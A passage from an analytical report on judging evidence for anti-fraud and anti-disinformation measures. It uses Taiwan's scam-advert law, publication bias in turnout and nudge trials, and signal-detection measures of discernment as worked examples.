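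The financial regulator, working with Meta and Google, collects reports of investment scam adverts. The count for the first five months of 2025 was 23,330, up 7.1% on the same months of 2024, according to 陳 (2025), a reporter for a Taiwanese financial news site.

| What someone counted | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake celebrity adverts found by the ministry's scanner, per week | over 30,000 (May 2024) | under 1,000 (June 2025) | −97% |
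| Adverts in police takedown figures, per month | about 16,000 (April to June 2024) | about 12,600 (January to May 2025) | −21% |
| Adverts collected by the financial regulator, per month | about 4,360 (January to May 2024) | about 4,670 (January to May 2025) | +7% |

The three can be reconciled if staffing limited how many adverts the police and the regulator could process. An office that can process 4,500 adverts a month will process about that many whether there are 300,000 or 30,000, and its count will start to fall only when adverts become hard to find. The regulator's monthly figure hardly moved between early 2024 and mid-2025, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the scanner may have been missing more of the adverts that people could still find. The published totals are consistent with both explanations, but an independent sample of the adverts that ordinary users see could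 show which is right.

Weekly counts also fluctuate. The ministry verified 3,401 online scams from public reports in the week to 3 May 2025, up 32% on the week before, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan sees 32% spike in online fraud cases in one week* (2025). Nothing in the article suggests that fraud itself grew that much.

### What else changed

In late May 2024, during the baseline month, MODA opened a mailbox where public figures could report adverts that impersonated them. By the end of August it had arrangements with 44 of them, and some said the problem was coming under control, according to a ministry statement carried by Tainan City Government (2024). The law was then a month old, and MODA did not issue its criteria for which platforms were large enough to be covered until 16 September, according to its *The Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Regulation of Internet Advertising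 Platforms* (2024).

By December the ministry was already reporting a decline in fake celebrity and investment adverts, according to AmCham Taiwan's *Taiwan Grapples with Intensifying Cybercrime* (2025), yet in one talk Tang dates the law's effect to January 2025. The ministry first fined Meta, by only NT$1 million, on 22 May 2025, about three weeks before it announced the fall to under 1,000 a week (Taipei Times, 2025). Some of the decline therefore came before the law had much force. The law could still be the cause, since platforms may tighten their rules early when they see a law coming, but a before-after figure cannot separate early compliance from other causes.

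The fall had several other causes. According to MODA, Meta introduced facial recognition to catch adverts that misuse celebrities' faces and trained its filters on scam messages the public had reported to the ministry. Google had been verifying advertisers worldwide since 2020 and had restricted financial adverts in Taiwan since 2022. Police dismantled more than 2,000 fraud rings and arrested nearly 16,000 suspects in seven months of 2025, according to TVBS News' *Taiwan dismantles 2,000 fraud rings in 7-month crackdown* (2025).

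Each party has credited the measure it was responsible for. The ministry attributed the fall in celebrity adverts to its AI scanning. TVBS News reported that the government's Anti-fraud Command Center has credited improved results to version 2.0 of its strategy. Meta credits its advertiser verification, facial recognition and automated detection, according to mashdigi's *Meta removed 780 million fraudulent ads in Taiwan* (the article's text says 7.8 million). Tang credits the law.

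Two other series give a rough idea of how much of the fall would have happened without the law. Reports of scam adverts on social media worldwide fell by more than half in the 15 months to December 2025, according to figures in mashdigi's article. Most of the countries in that total did not have Taiwan's law, although many had Meta's new filters. Scam calls and texts in Taiwan, which advertiser verification does not cover, fell by 37% in 2025. Taiwan's national news agency, CNA, reported that figure from the records of the company behind the caller-identification app Whoscall. Something besides advertiser checks was reducing fraud in Taiwan, perhaps the arrests.

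A generous allowance would halve the 30,000 adverts a week for regression to the 2023 level, then halve the result for the worldwide decline, leaving 7,500. The ministry's figure of under 1,000 is still at least 87% lower. This calculation uses percentages borrowed from elsewhere and assumes that the scanner caught as large a share of the adverts in 2025 as in 2024. If that share had dropped to a quarter of its 2024 level, the true number would be nearly 4,000 and the unexplained fall about half.

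### Where the fraudsters went

A measure can succeed in one channel because the activity moves to another, which evaluators call displacement. Meta warned in December 2025 that fraud groups were turning from adverts to private messages in which they pose as people the victim knows. In September 2026 MODA listed alerts in private messages and friend requests among its priorities for the year, according to its *Ministry of Digital Affairs Strengthens Efforts to Combat Fraud at the Source*. A scanner that reads public adverts would not detect fraud in these channels.

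In August 2026 police figures also showed losses from one-page shopping scams and scam posts up by 733% and cases up by 56%, according to KOCPC's *Meta announced its anti-fraud results in Taiwan* (2026). KOCPC gives neither the starting amount nor the period, so the 733% could be a large increase in losses or a small one from a low base. In 2025 police also warned of criminals using AI to pose as police officers and prosecutors, a type of fraud that cost victims NT$6.2 billion between January and July, according to Focus Taiwan's *CIB warns public to stay alert to fake AI police, prosecutor fraud* (2025).

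Deepfake impersonation continued too. In August 2026, fraudsters promoted investment schemes on social media with fake videos of Lin Hsiu-ming, the chairman of the Taiwan Stock Exchange, according to OECD's *AI Deepfake Scam Impersonates Taiwan Stock Exchange Chairman* (2026). One case is little evidence about the rate, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem is "all but solved".

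Displacement is especially easy to miss after a ban. Taiwan blocked the Chinese app Xiaohongshu (RedNote) in December 2025. Eight months later, officials announced that scams through the app had fallen sharply in number and value, and one called the effect clear, according to *中国「小紅書」アクセス遮断から8カ月 関連詐欺被害は件数・金額とも大幅減／台湾* (フォーカス台湾, the Japanese edition of Focus Taiwan, 2026). Scams through an app will fall when people can no longer open it, so an evaluation should check whether the same people lost money somewhere else.

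Scammers moving to other channels did not cancel the gain, because total losses, which include every channel, also fell. KOCPC reports that police recorded 71% less money lost and 43% fewer cases in July 2026 than in August 2024. Losses from fake investments, the kind of fraud that the celebrity adverts mostly promoted, had fallen by more than 70% by December 2025, according to mashdigi.

Scam losses fell later than scam adverts, and by less. In July 2025, the month after the ministry announced its 97% fall in adverts, victims were losing NT$275 million a day, according to Focus Taiwan. That is about NT$8.5 billion for the month, above the 2025 monthly average of about NT$7.4 billion, calculated from the annual total of NT$89.3 billion in another KOCPC article. By March 2026 the monthly figure was about NT$5 billion. DKI APCSS says losses halved in the first 12 months, falling by nearly US$700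 million a month. But if victims were still losing about US$280 million a month in July 2025, a halving would have saved only about that much, so the US$700 million and US$280 million figures cannot come from the same police series.

August 2024 is a convenient starting point because police launched the public dashboard that holds these figures around then. It was also the month after the law took effect, and it followed a record year. A longer series with a single definition would show how far losses had risen before they fell. The Control Yuan's total for 2023 cannot extend the series backwards. It was about 20,000 cases for the whole year, while the dashboard shows 14,273 for March 2026 alone, so the two must define a case differently.

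### The case for the law

Defenders of the law argue that it changed who bears the risk. Tang says that before the law, platforms earned money on every view of a scam advert, and scam adverts paid more per click than those of small businesses. Under the law, a platform that runs an advert without checking the advertiser can be liable for the victim's losses as well as a fine. Tang also stresses that Taiwan bans no content, but requires a real person to stand behind each advert, "not half a million puppet accounts". Citizens worked out the proposals in an online assembly, where more than 85% were happy with the package and the rest said they could live with it. That is a good reason to think the law is legitimate, but it isn't evidence that the law caused the fall in scam adverts.

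The argument about incentives is plausible, and the size of the fall supports it. Regression, a worldwide decline and more arrests could together explain a good part of the drop, but they are unlikely to explain a 97% fall in the scanner's count. The fall in investment fraud losses also supports the argument, because fewer fake celebrity adverts should mean fewer losses of that kind. It is reasonable to believe that these adverts became much rarer on the big platforms in Taiwan between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and that the government's package as a whole was a large part of the reason.

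The 94% fall cannot be attributed to the verification rule alone, because too many other things changed at the same time. It does not show that deepfake fraud in general fell by 94%, and it cannot be used to predict how the same rule would affect political deepfakes. Fraudsters have to pay for adverts to reach strangers, so checking who pays obstructs them directly. Someone who wants to discredit a candidate can post a video for free and let supporters share it.

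### Counts that rise because someone looked harder

The same change in counting can make an effective measure look like a failure. The number of items an organisation finds is

number found = number that exist × share detected

Suppose an election commission finds 300 of the 1,000 deepfakes in circulation. By the next election it has hired more staff and bought better software, so it finds 60% of the 800 then circulating, or 480. Its count has risen by 60% even though the number of deepfakes has fallen by 20%. These numbers are invented, but the problem affects any official tally of election deepfakes. A commission can check for it by running its old detection method on a sample of the new material.

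Taiwan has several counts like this. *【防詐新規】數發部聯手5業者，封鎖前先警示* (張, 2026), a column on new warnings about scam websites, gives official figures of about 3,100 reports of such sites in the busiest month of 2024, 17,300 in 2025 and 33,200 in May 2026. The money lost to fraud fell by more than half over much the same period. Some of the rise in reports may come from scams moving from adverts to websites, but the ministry had also built a new reporting system, and more people had learned to use it. The system had received more than 22,000 fraud reports by June 2025, according to the Taipei Times, and more than a million by July 2026, according to MODA's *United Against Fraud*.

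A few people can drive a count of public reports. In June 2025 the ministry said that most tips had come from 28 people, each of whom had reported more than 1,000 scams. That makes more than 28,000 reports, but the same article gives a figure of 22,000, so one of the figures is wrong. Either way, if a handful of those people had stopped reporting for a month, the ministry could have announced a success even if the number of scam adverts had not fallen.

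Meta's removal figures are ambiguous in the same way. Meta took down 7.8 million scam adverts aimed at Taiwan from March 2024 to December 2025, about 350,000 a month, and 3.1 million from January to mid-July 2026, about 480,000 a month. The increase could reflect more effort by Meta or more scam adverts submitted by fraudsters. It would help to know how many scam adverts users saw before Meta removed them.

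### Quiet elections

Claims that a country protected its election from disinformation often rest on the absence of a fake that changed the result. Taiwan's presidential election on 13 January 2024 is a common example. Fake videos and recordings circulated before the vote, none seems to have decided it, and admirers of Taiwan's approach have credited its early public warnings and fast fact-checking. They may be right, but the result is weak evidence because Lai Ching-te won by more than six percentage points. About 14 million people voted, so fakes that changed the minds of 140,000 of them would have moved the margin by a point or two, and Lai would still have won.

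A quiet election is also what one would usually expect without any countermeasure. Suppose that, in countries like Taiwan, a damaging deepfake scandal hits one election in ten, and that a good prebunking campaign would halve the risk to one in twenty. Someone who thinks it equally likely that the campaign works and that it does nothing then watches a quiet election. The probability that it works becomes

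0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

If a campaign is equally likely to halve the risk of a scandal at each election, from 10% to 5%, or to have no effect, one quiet election raises the probability that it works from 50% to about 51%. Three in a row would raise it to 54%. A scandal in the first election would instead lower it to 33%, since 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10) = 1/3. A quiet election is therefore weak evidence even for a campaign that halves the risk. To distinguish a 5% rate from a 10% rate by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need more than 400 elections with the campaign and as many without it.

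Governments often bring in rules after an election with a deepfake scandal. If scandals are rare, regression to the mean will probably make the next election quieter even if the rules do nothing. "Quiet" is also ambiguous. A low number of detected deepfakes may reflect few deepfakes or little detection, and there may be few news stories only because journalists had grown used to deepfakes. Attackers may not have tried very hard, or may have spread their material in private groups where nobody was counting.

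Anyone who calls the US midterm elections of November 2026 quiet and credits a law or a platform's policy also needs a comparable earlier election, which is hard to find. The 2022 midterms took place three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when convincing fakes were much harder to make. The 2024 election was presidential, with different candidates, far more attention and higher turnout. But unlike Taiwan's single national contest, the midterms include hundreds of separate races in states with different laws on election deepfakes. Comparing deepfakes across those races, using one method of detection for all of them, would provide much stronger evidence than observing that nothing terrible happened.

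## Publication bias: the studies that never appear

Controlled trials account for drift and regression to the mean, but published trials can mislead as a group even when each one is sound. Researchers are more likely to write up striking results than dull ones, and journals are more likely to accept them. The resulting distortion is called publication bias. A journal search for evidence on voter lotteries will not turn up the Los Angeles flyer trial, whatever it showed.

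### What a filter does to an average

Suppose a prebunking video lowers belief in a fake recording by 1 percentage point, and many research teams test it. Each team has about 4,200 users per group, and about 30% of the control group believe the fake, so each estimate has a standard error of about 1 point. By chance, one team finds a fall of 2.3 points, another finds 0.4, and a few find that the video slightly raised belief.

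By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, which happens when the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Here a team needs to find a fall of at least 1.96 points, which is 0.96 standard errors more than the true effect. About 17% of the estimates on a bell curve lie that far out. Their average is

true effect + standard error × (height of the curve at 0.96 ÷ share of estimates beyond it)
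= 1 + 1 × (0.252 ÷ 0.169) ≈ 2.5 points

If journals published only those results, readers would find unanimous evidence for an effect two and a half times the real one, even though no team had made a mistake. The other 83% of the trials, which average about 0.7 points, would go unpublished.

Publication bias distorts the results of small trials most, because their estimates have to be further from the truth to reach significance. In the table, the true effect is always 1 point and only the size of the trial changes.

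| Users in each group | Standard error | Share of trials that find a significant fall | Average fall in those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67,200 | 0.25 points | 98% | 1.0 points |
| 16,800 | 0.5 points | 52% | 1.4 points |
| 4,200 | 1 point | 17% | 2.5 points |
| 1,050 | 2 points | 7% | 4.8 points |

Now suppose the video does nothing. With 4,200 users in each group, 2.5% of trials will still find a significant fall by luck, and those trials will report an average fall of 2.3 points. A reader who sees only the published results could hardly tell this video from one that works a little, whose published trials report an average of 2.5 points. The number of failed trials would distinguish them, since about 17 in 100 trials succeed for the video that works a little and two or three in 100 for the useless one, but the reader can't see the failed trials.

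### Turnout trials, from 41 voters to a million

If journals favour significant results, reported effects should shrink as samples grow. *Testing for Publication Bias in Political Science* (Gerber, Green and Nickerson, 2001) found this pattern in experiments on getting people to vote.

In early studies of voter turnout, the reported effects shrank sharply as samples grew. *Field Experiments on Voter Mobilization* (Gerber and Green, 2017) lists twelve comparisons from before 1998. In one, from Ann Arbor, Michigan, in 1953, doorstep canvassing raised turnout by 42 percentage points in a sample of 41 voters. In Chicago in 1924, a mailing raised it by 1 point among 3,969. The six comparisons with fewer than 100 voters average 24 points, the three with 220 to 276 voters average 14, and the three with more than 2,600 average 6. If 41 voters are split evenly between treatment and control and about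 half of them would vote anyway, only a difference of about 31 points or more is statistically significant.

Small studies might also have used stronger methods, since a researcher with 41 subjects can visit them all. Comparing only the mailings removes most of that difference. They raised turnout by 26 points among 43 voters, 19 among 80, 4 among 268, 9 among 3,676 and 1 among 3,969. The effect didn't shrink steadily as the trials grew, but it was much smaller in the two largest trials than in the two smallest.

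In much larger experiments in 2002, two commercial phone banks called 60,000 people in Iowa and Michigan, and researchers compared them with more than a million people who were not called for the study. The calls raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points among the people the callers spoke to, or one extra voter for every 280. The early phone experiments had reported gains of 9 to 23 points. Some of the drop could be real, because people may have grown tired of unsolicited calls, but Gerber and Green saw no decline in effects over time within the early studies.

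Mann and Haenschen's *A meta-analysis of voter mobilization tactics by electoral salience* pooled 240 American trials, including unpublished reports from civic and political groups. An ordinary letter raised turnout by 0.46 points in low-profile elections and 0.28 in national ones. Letters that used social pressure raised it by 2.5 and 1.4 points, and canvassing raised it by 4.6 and 3.1 points among people who spoke to a canvasser. So some effects remained when unpublished studies were included. Campaigners who had planned around the early studies would still have knocked on doors, but they would have expected several times more votes than canvassing produced.

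Even that collection has gaps. Mann and Haenschen note that campaign groups keep some trials private to hide good tactics from rivals and failures from everyone, so it is unknown which way the missing trials would move the averages. Only 40 of the 240 trials took place in presidential election years, when effects are hard to detect, and ordinary mail in those years had an average effect of only 0.05 points. Mann and Haenschen suspect that more null results from presidential years were never published.

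### Nudges in journals and in government files

The best measure of publication bias comes from a case where researchers could see every trial, published or not. Two large American "nudge units", teams that run trials of nudges for federal agencies and city governments, had kept a report on every trial since 2015. A nudge is a small change in how a choice is presented, such as a reminder or a simpler letter, that neither forbids anything nor changes the money at stake by much. The units shared all their reports with DellaVigna and Linos (2022), and *RCTs to Scale* compares the 126 usable randomised trials, covering 23 million people, with a sample of nudge trials from academic journals.

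In journal studies, nudges raised take-up of whatever they promoted by an average of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for trials in government files. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the 7.3-point gap. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges.

In their working paper of the same title, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) report that a typical group had 484 people in a journal trial and 10,006 in a government trial. Journal papers whose strongest result was just significant outnumbered those whose strongest result just missed significance by more than four to one. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published. Staff or academics had written up 16 of the nudge units' 126 trials as academic papers, and significant results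 were over-represented among these too.

The files also show that reading only the journals makes experts too optimistic. Before seeing the results, a group of researchers and practitioners forecast the average effect of the government trials. Their median forecast was 4 points, almost three times too high. People who worked on nudges for a living came closer, forecasting 1.95 points. An official who asks an academic how well a countermeasure works should expect a similarly optimistic answer, since the academic has mostly read about the successes.

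Selective publication is therefore another cause of voltage drop, besides the poor publicity that weakened Peru's fines. If a trial was published because chance inflated its result, the rollout it inspired can have a smaller effect than the trial found, even when delivery is perfect.

### Which countermeasures researchers study

Disinformation research seems to have no complete archive like the one the nudge units have. Reviewers can still measure which countermeasures get studied, and studies are spread very unevenly across them.

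Courchesne, Ilhardt and Shapiro (2021), in *Review of social science research on the impact of countermeasures*, found 223 studies since 1972 that could provide some evidence about cause and effect. Three quarters of them tested what the review calls disinformation disclosure, which is mostly fact-checking. Thirty percent tested labels and 11% tested literacy training, with some studies counted more than once. One study looked at limits on distribution and one at tools for reporting content. None looked at removing accounts, the best-known action platforms take, or at measures aimed at the people who produce disinformation.

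Part of the reason is that fact-checking experiments are easy to run. A researcher can show people a false claim and a correction in an online survey. Courchesne and colleagues call such experiments "predictably publishable". Of the 56 studies of social media, 52 used a simulated feed or posts made to look real, and four measured what happened on a real platform.

Later reviews found much the same. Carnegie Endowment's *Countering Disinformation Effectively* (2024) rates ten measures on how well researchers understand them, how well they work and how easily they scale, and none does well on all three. Fact-checking has the strongest research behind it. The evidence on removing networks of fake accounts consists of fragments such as unverified company statements, draft studies by platforms and reports from US intelligence. Independent researchers had not directly tested changes to recommendation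 algorithms as a remedy for disinformation. King, in *What We Know and What We Don't Know About Combatting Misinformation*, reviewed more than 450 papers and found that fact-checking, debunking and media literacy still dominated, while few papers studied cutting off advertising money or improving the tools users have for reporting content.

An unstudied measure may still work. Taiwan requires platforms to check who pays for an advert, which acts on the people who produce the fraud, but a search of this literature would find almost nothing on such rules. A ministry that chose only from well-studied options would end up with fact-checks and labels, which are well studied partly because survey researchers can test them cheaply.

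The UK's Government Office for Science commissioned the most recent synthesis, *False and Misleading Information* (Baird, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It draws on 228 reviews and calls the evidence for prebunking strong, but finds far less evidence on climate, elections and harm to marginalised groups than on health. Because it relies mainly on reviews from peer-reviewed journals, it too will miss most trials that never reached a journal. Any errors in the meta-analyses it cites also carry over. *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation* (Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticises one of the prebunking meta-analyses cited in the synthesis.

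### What platforms and organisers choose to release

In most fields, studies go unpublished because researchers abandon them or journals reject them. Studies of interventions against AI disinformation may also go unpublished because the company that ran them kept the results private. Only a platform can experiment on its whole service, and it has no general duty to publish what it finds.

Suppose a platform tests 20 versions of a label, none of which has any effect, and each test has a standard error of 1 point. On average, the best of the 20 will appear to reduce belief by about 1.9 points, and there is a 40% chance that at least one version will show a statistically significant fall. The platform could announce the best result using only accurate figures, but because of regression to the mean, a new test on new users would be expected to show no effect.

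Companies sometimes have a reason to understate how well an intervention works. A change to the feed that reduced falsehoods might also reduce the time people spend on the site, and a company that didn't want a regulator to require the change would benefit more from a test in which it failed. So a reader has to consider which result the sponsor would have preferred before guessing the direction of the bias.

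Platforms' official reports don't make up for the missing studies. Baird and colleagues cite Mündges and Park's analysis of reports by Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and X under the EU's code of practice on disinformation. Compliance averaged 1.9 out of 3, and nearly two thirds of the numerical data points were missing or unsound. Nobody developed the indicators that were supposed to show whether the code reduced disinformation.

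Companies can also influence research that universities publish. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken funding from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the papers had a tie that a reader could identify from the paper itself. The ties were most common in studies of why people share misinformation, and sparse in studies of platforms' design and networks.

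A tie to a company doesn't make a result wrong. The definition is broad enough to include a single paper co-written with a Microsoft researcher within the journal's disclosure period, and companies can supply data that nobody else has. The study also can't show whether the companies changed what researchers worked on or supported people who already had those interests. In either case, policymakers who read the leading journals will find more studies on what users do wrong than on what platforms do wrong.

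Campaign organisers have less data than platforms but the same freedom to choose what they publish. The Philadelphia Citizen ran a lottery and published its own evaluation of it. If a similar site elsewhere ran one and turnout fell, it would have had little reason to publish the result. Publication bias therefore affects before-after stories too, and probably more strongly, because organisers aren't expected to report failures to any journal or registry.

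### How to look for the missing studies

A reader can look for unpublished studies in trial registries. Many researchers now preregister their trials by depositing a dated plan of the outcomes, sample size and analysis before they collect the data. Social scientists often use the Open Science Framework or the American Economic Association's registry of randomised trials. Searching for the countermeasure, the sponsor and the names of the main researchers gives a list of trials that somebody intended to run. If a trial should have finished two years ago and has no published result, it is worth emailing the researchers. If 15 teams registered a trial of a label and five published, the reader at least knows that two thirds of the registered trials are missing from the published evidence.

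Many trials are never registered. DellaVigna and Linos found no preregistered paper among the 26 journal papers in their sample, and companies rarely register internal tests. Some journals now accept a trial based on its plan, before anyone knows the result, an arrangement called a registered report. Mann and Haenschen want journals to do this for turnout trials in high-profile elections. Results published this way deserve extra weight because the journal did not select them for statistical significance.

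The next step is to compare the plan with the paper. Suppose the plan named belief in false headlines as the main outcome, but the paper leads with how confident people felt about spotting fakes. The researchers may have had a good reason, but they may also have measured several things and put the best result first. A useless video tested on five unrelated outcomes has a 12% chance of showing a significant improvement on at least one, compared with 2.5% for one outcome chosen in advance. The sample size, number of groups and registration date are worth checking too.

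When there are ten or more trials of the same measure, a funnel plot can reveal publication bias. Each trial is a dot, with its estimated effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, so that the most precise trials are at the top. If every trial were published and the true effect were the same in all of them, the dots would form an upside-down funnel, narrow at the top and spreading evenly below. When small trials with weak or negative results are missing, one of the bottom corners is empty and the average shifts towards the other side. Egger's test measures this asymmetry by checking whether estimated effects grow as standard errors grow.

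*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging*, which covers messages that tell people how others behave, found too many positive results among the imprecise studies in its funnel plot, and Egger's test confirmed the asymmetry. But according to the review, funnel plots and Egger's test often lack the power to give a conclusive answer, so a symmetrical plot doesn't prove that no studies are missing. A plot can also be asymmetrical without publication bias. For example, nudges delivered in person tend to have smaller samples than letters, and they may also work better.

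Statisticians can then try to correct the average. A selection model, for example, estimates how much less likely non-significant trials are to appear and gives more weight to the ones that did. Suppose there are 1,000 trials of the video that lowers belief by 1 point, each with a standard error of 1 point. All 168 significant results appear, along with 83 of the other 832, or one in ten. The published average is 1.9 points. Counting each of the 83 ten times, to stand in for the trials that never appeared, returns the average to 1. But an analyst who thought one in five had appeared would count each of them five times and get 1.2.

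Different corrections can disagree by much more than that. In their working paper, DellaVigna and Linos applied two to the same journal trials, whose average effect was 8.7 points. Adjusting for how small an effect each trial could detect brought the estimate down to about 1 point, which would explain the whole gap with the government files. A selection model gave 3.2 points, with a confidence interval from about −0.5 to 6.9. They also found that assuming true effects follow a bell curve, as is common in meta-analysis, would bias the result. Critics can fairly object that analysts could get the answer they want by choosing among such methods.

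That is a good reason to distrust any single corrected figure, but not a reason to trust the uncorrected one, since both corrections put the effect of the journal nudges far below 8.7 points. A reader should look for several corrections, preferably ones the analysts committed to in advance, and treat the results as a range. If the measure would be worth its cost at every value in the range, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If it would be worth it at 3 points but not at 1, another large trial will help more than another correction.

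A corrected estimate that is no longer significant also doesn't show that a measure is useless. According to the review of social norms messages, earlier work found that the evidence for nudging was no longer significant after a correction for publication bias. The nudge units' complete files, which need no correction, show a clear average gain of 1.4 points. The trials differ, so this isn't a direct test of the correction, but a method that has to estimate the results of missing studies can easily miss a small real effect.

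Anyone buying, funding or regulating a countermeasure can avoid guessing about missing studies by asking its sponsor for a list of every test it ran, including those it stopped early, with the dates, versions, countries, group sizes and results. Suppose a company has published two tests of a prebunking video that average 2.5 points, and the list shows ten more that average 0.7, which brings the average of all twelve to 1 point. If the company refuses to provide the list, the buyer should treat the published figure as the best of an unknown number of attempts, and can make the purchase depend on a new test of the same video, with the plan registered first and the result published either way.

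## Choosing the outcome to measure

Even if a company shares every test it ran, counts of video views don't show whether fewer people fall for fakes. A countermeasure has to work through several steps: people encounter it, notice it, judge some content differently because of it, share different things, behave differently and come to less harm. Some people drop out at each step, so a gain at one step is only weak evidence of a gain at the next.

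| Step | Typical figure | What a better figure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Views, reach, number of people trained | Someone delivered the measure |
| Noticing | Share who remember the label or video | People paid attention to it |
| Belief | Share who take a fake for real, or a real item for a fake | People judged differently when a researcher asked |
| Sharing | Reposts of false and of true items | Less false content reached other people |
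| Later behaviour | Votes, payments, purchases | The change in belief affected what people did |
| Harm | Money lost, reputations damaged | Someone is better off |

Reach, views, awareness and "people trained" measure only whether an intervention was delivered. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues, 2025) describes two advertising campaigns on Twitter (now X) that showed users either a 30-second prebunking video about emotional manipulation or an unrelated control video. Twitter counted 140,892 views, at a cost of about 11 cents each. But it aimed the adverts at only about 30% of the users on the researchers' lists and replaced the rest with other people. The researchers estimated that about 7.5% of the 967,640 listed users could have seen a video, and nobody knew which ones.

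Harm matters most, but it is usually rare and has many other causes, so a trial that measured only harm would often miss a real effect. Earlier steps on the way to harm are easier to measure but also easier to misread. In Peru, for instance, fines for not voting raised turnout mostly by adding blank or invalid votes. A sensible compromise is to measure the latest step at which the countermeasure could plausibly make a detectable difference.

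### Discernment and response bias

Most experiments measure belief, and belief in false items can fall without anyone getting better at spotting them. Suppose researchers show people a mixture of true and false items and ask which are true. Before a media literacy campaign, people judge 70% of the true items and 40% of the false items to be true. Afterwards, the figures are 60% and 30%. The campaigners can accurately announce that belief in falsehoods fell by a quarter, although belief in true items also fell by 10 percentage points.

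Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study memory, separates two possible reasons for the fall. Each item leaves a person with some impression of how truthful it is. The impressions from true items form a bell curve, and those from false items form another one lower down the scale. A person calls an item true when the impression passes a threshold. Discernment is the distance between the two curves, and response bias is the position of the threshold. If the curves have the same spread, the formulas are

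d′ = z(H) − z(F)
c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(70%) is 0.524. Shares below half give the same numbers with a minus sign. The sensitivity, d′, is 0 for someone who is guessing and rises as the curves separate. The criterion, c, is 0 when the threshold lies midway between the curves, negative when people lean towards "true" and positive when they lean towards "false". In the example,

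before: d′ = 0.524 + 0.253 ≈ 0.78, c = −(0.524 − 0.253) / 2 ≈ −0.14
after: d′ = 0.253 + 0.524 ≈ 0.78, c = −(0.253 − 0.524) / 2 ≈ +0.14

The campaign made people more suspicious of everything and no better at telling true from false. If F had fallen to 30% while H stayed at 70%, d′ would have risen to 1.05.

Many researchers measure discernment more simply, as H minus F. That gap is 30 points both before and after the campaign, so it gives the right answer here, but it can be misleading in other cases. A very trusting group with the same d′ of 0.78 might accept 95% of true items and 81% of false ones. If a warning moves their threshold to the midpoint, they will accept 65% of true items and 35% of false ones. The gap grows from 14 points to 30, although their ability to tell true from false has not changed.

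Rating scales have the same problem. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, modelled groups with identical discernment who rated news from 1 to 7. The gap between average ratings of true and false news was 1.0 for people who used the whole scale and 2.2 for people who mostly answered 1 or 7. Higham and colleagues recommend AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen true item gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one. AUC barely differed between the groups. When they reanalysed a trial of the *Bad News* game using AUC, the apparent gain in discernment disappeared.

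Accuracy on only real items or only fake ones cannot separate discernment from bias. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), viewers were right about only 64% of authentic video clips, often calling them AI-generated. Excessive suspicion may explain this, but if the same viewers had also taken 36% of AI-generated clips for real, the bias measure c would be 0 and the errors would show only that the task was hard.

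### What the mix of content does

The campaign that lowered H and F by 10 points each looks harmless in an experiment with equal numbers of true and false items, because the gains and losses cancel. But most people's feeds contain far more true items than false ones. For example, a feed of 1,000 items might contain 20 false ones.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False items believed (of 20) | 8 | 6 | −2 |
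| True items believed (of 980) | 686 | 588 | −98 |
| Wrong judgements in all | 302 | 398 | +96 |

The campaign removes 2 false beliefs and 98 true ones. It could still do more good than harm if believing a falsehood is more than 49 times as harmful as doubting a truth. Someone who believes a cloned voice begging for money may lose their savings, while someone who doubts a report about a new bus route loses very little. An evaluator who thinks the campaign is worthwhile should state the ratio this judgment requires.

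The mix also affects test scores. In a test with 13 false items and 7 true ones, the same shift adds 1.3 correct answers on the false items and removes 0.7 on the true ones, so the average score rises although participants are no better at telling true from false. The uneven mix may even cause the shift. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that some of the general scepticism in experiments may come from their design, such as the use of more false items than true ones.

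### Do countermeasures make people doubt true news?

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Each participant saw two posts on a mock Facebook page. Depending on the group, the posts contained fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation, each in a standard version or one the researchers had redesigned to do less damage. A control group saw none of these. Participants then rated the accuracy of three true claims and two invented ones on a four-point scale.

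In the United States, a standard fact-check that named the politician behind a claim lowered ratings of false claims by 0.35 points and raised scepticism towards true ones by 0.11. Standard news coverage of misinformation lowered belief in false claims by 0.14 points and raised scepticism towards true ones by 0.13. Only the fact-checks improved discernment in the United States. In Poland, nothing improved discernment, and standard news coverage made it worse. The effects in Hong Kong were not significant. The redesigned versions did no better than the originals.

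The benefit of even the American fact-check, the better of these two results, depends on the mix of true and false content. The fact-check reduced belief in a false claim about 3.3 times as much as belief in a true one. If the same effects held in a feed with 49 true items for each false one, the total loss of belief in true items would be about 15 times the total loss in false ones.

The researchers had not planned to measure discernment and added the measure at reviewers' request. The study used only three true claims, a small sample of the news, and all the American effects had disappeared within a week. An *Author Correction* (2024) added funding from Facebook/Meta, already mentioned in the acknowledgements, to the declaration of interests.

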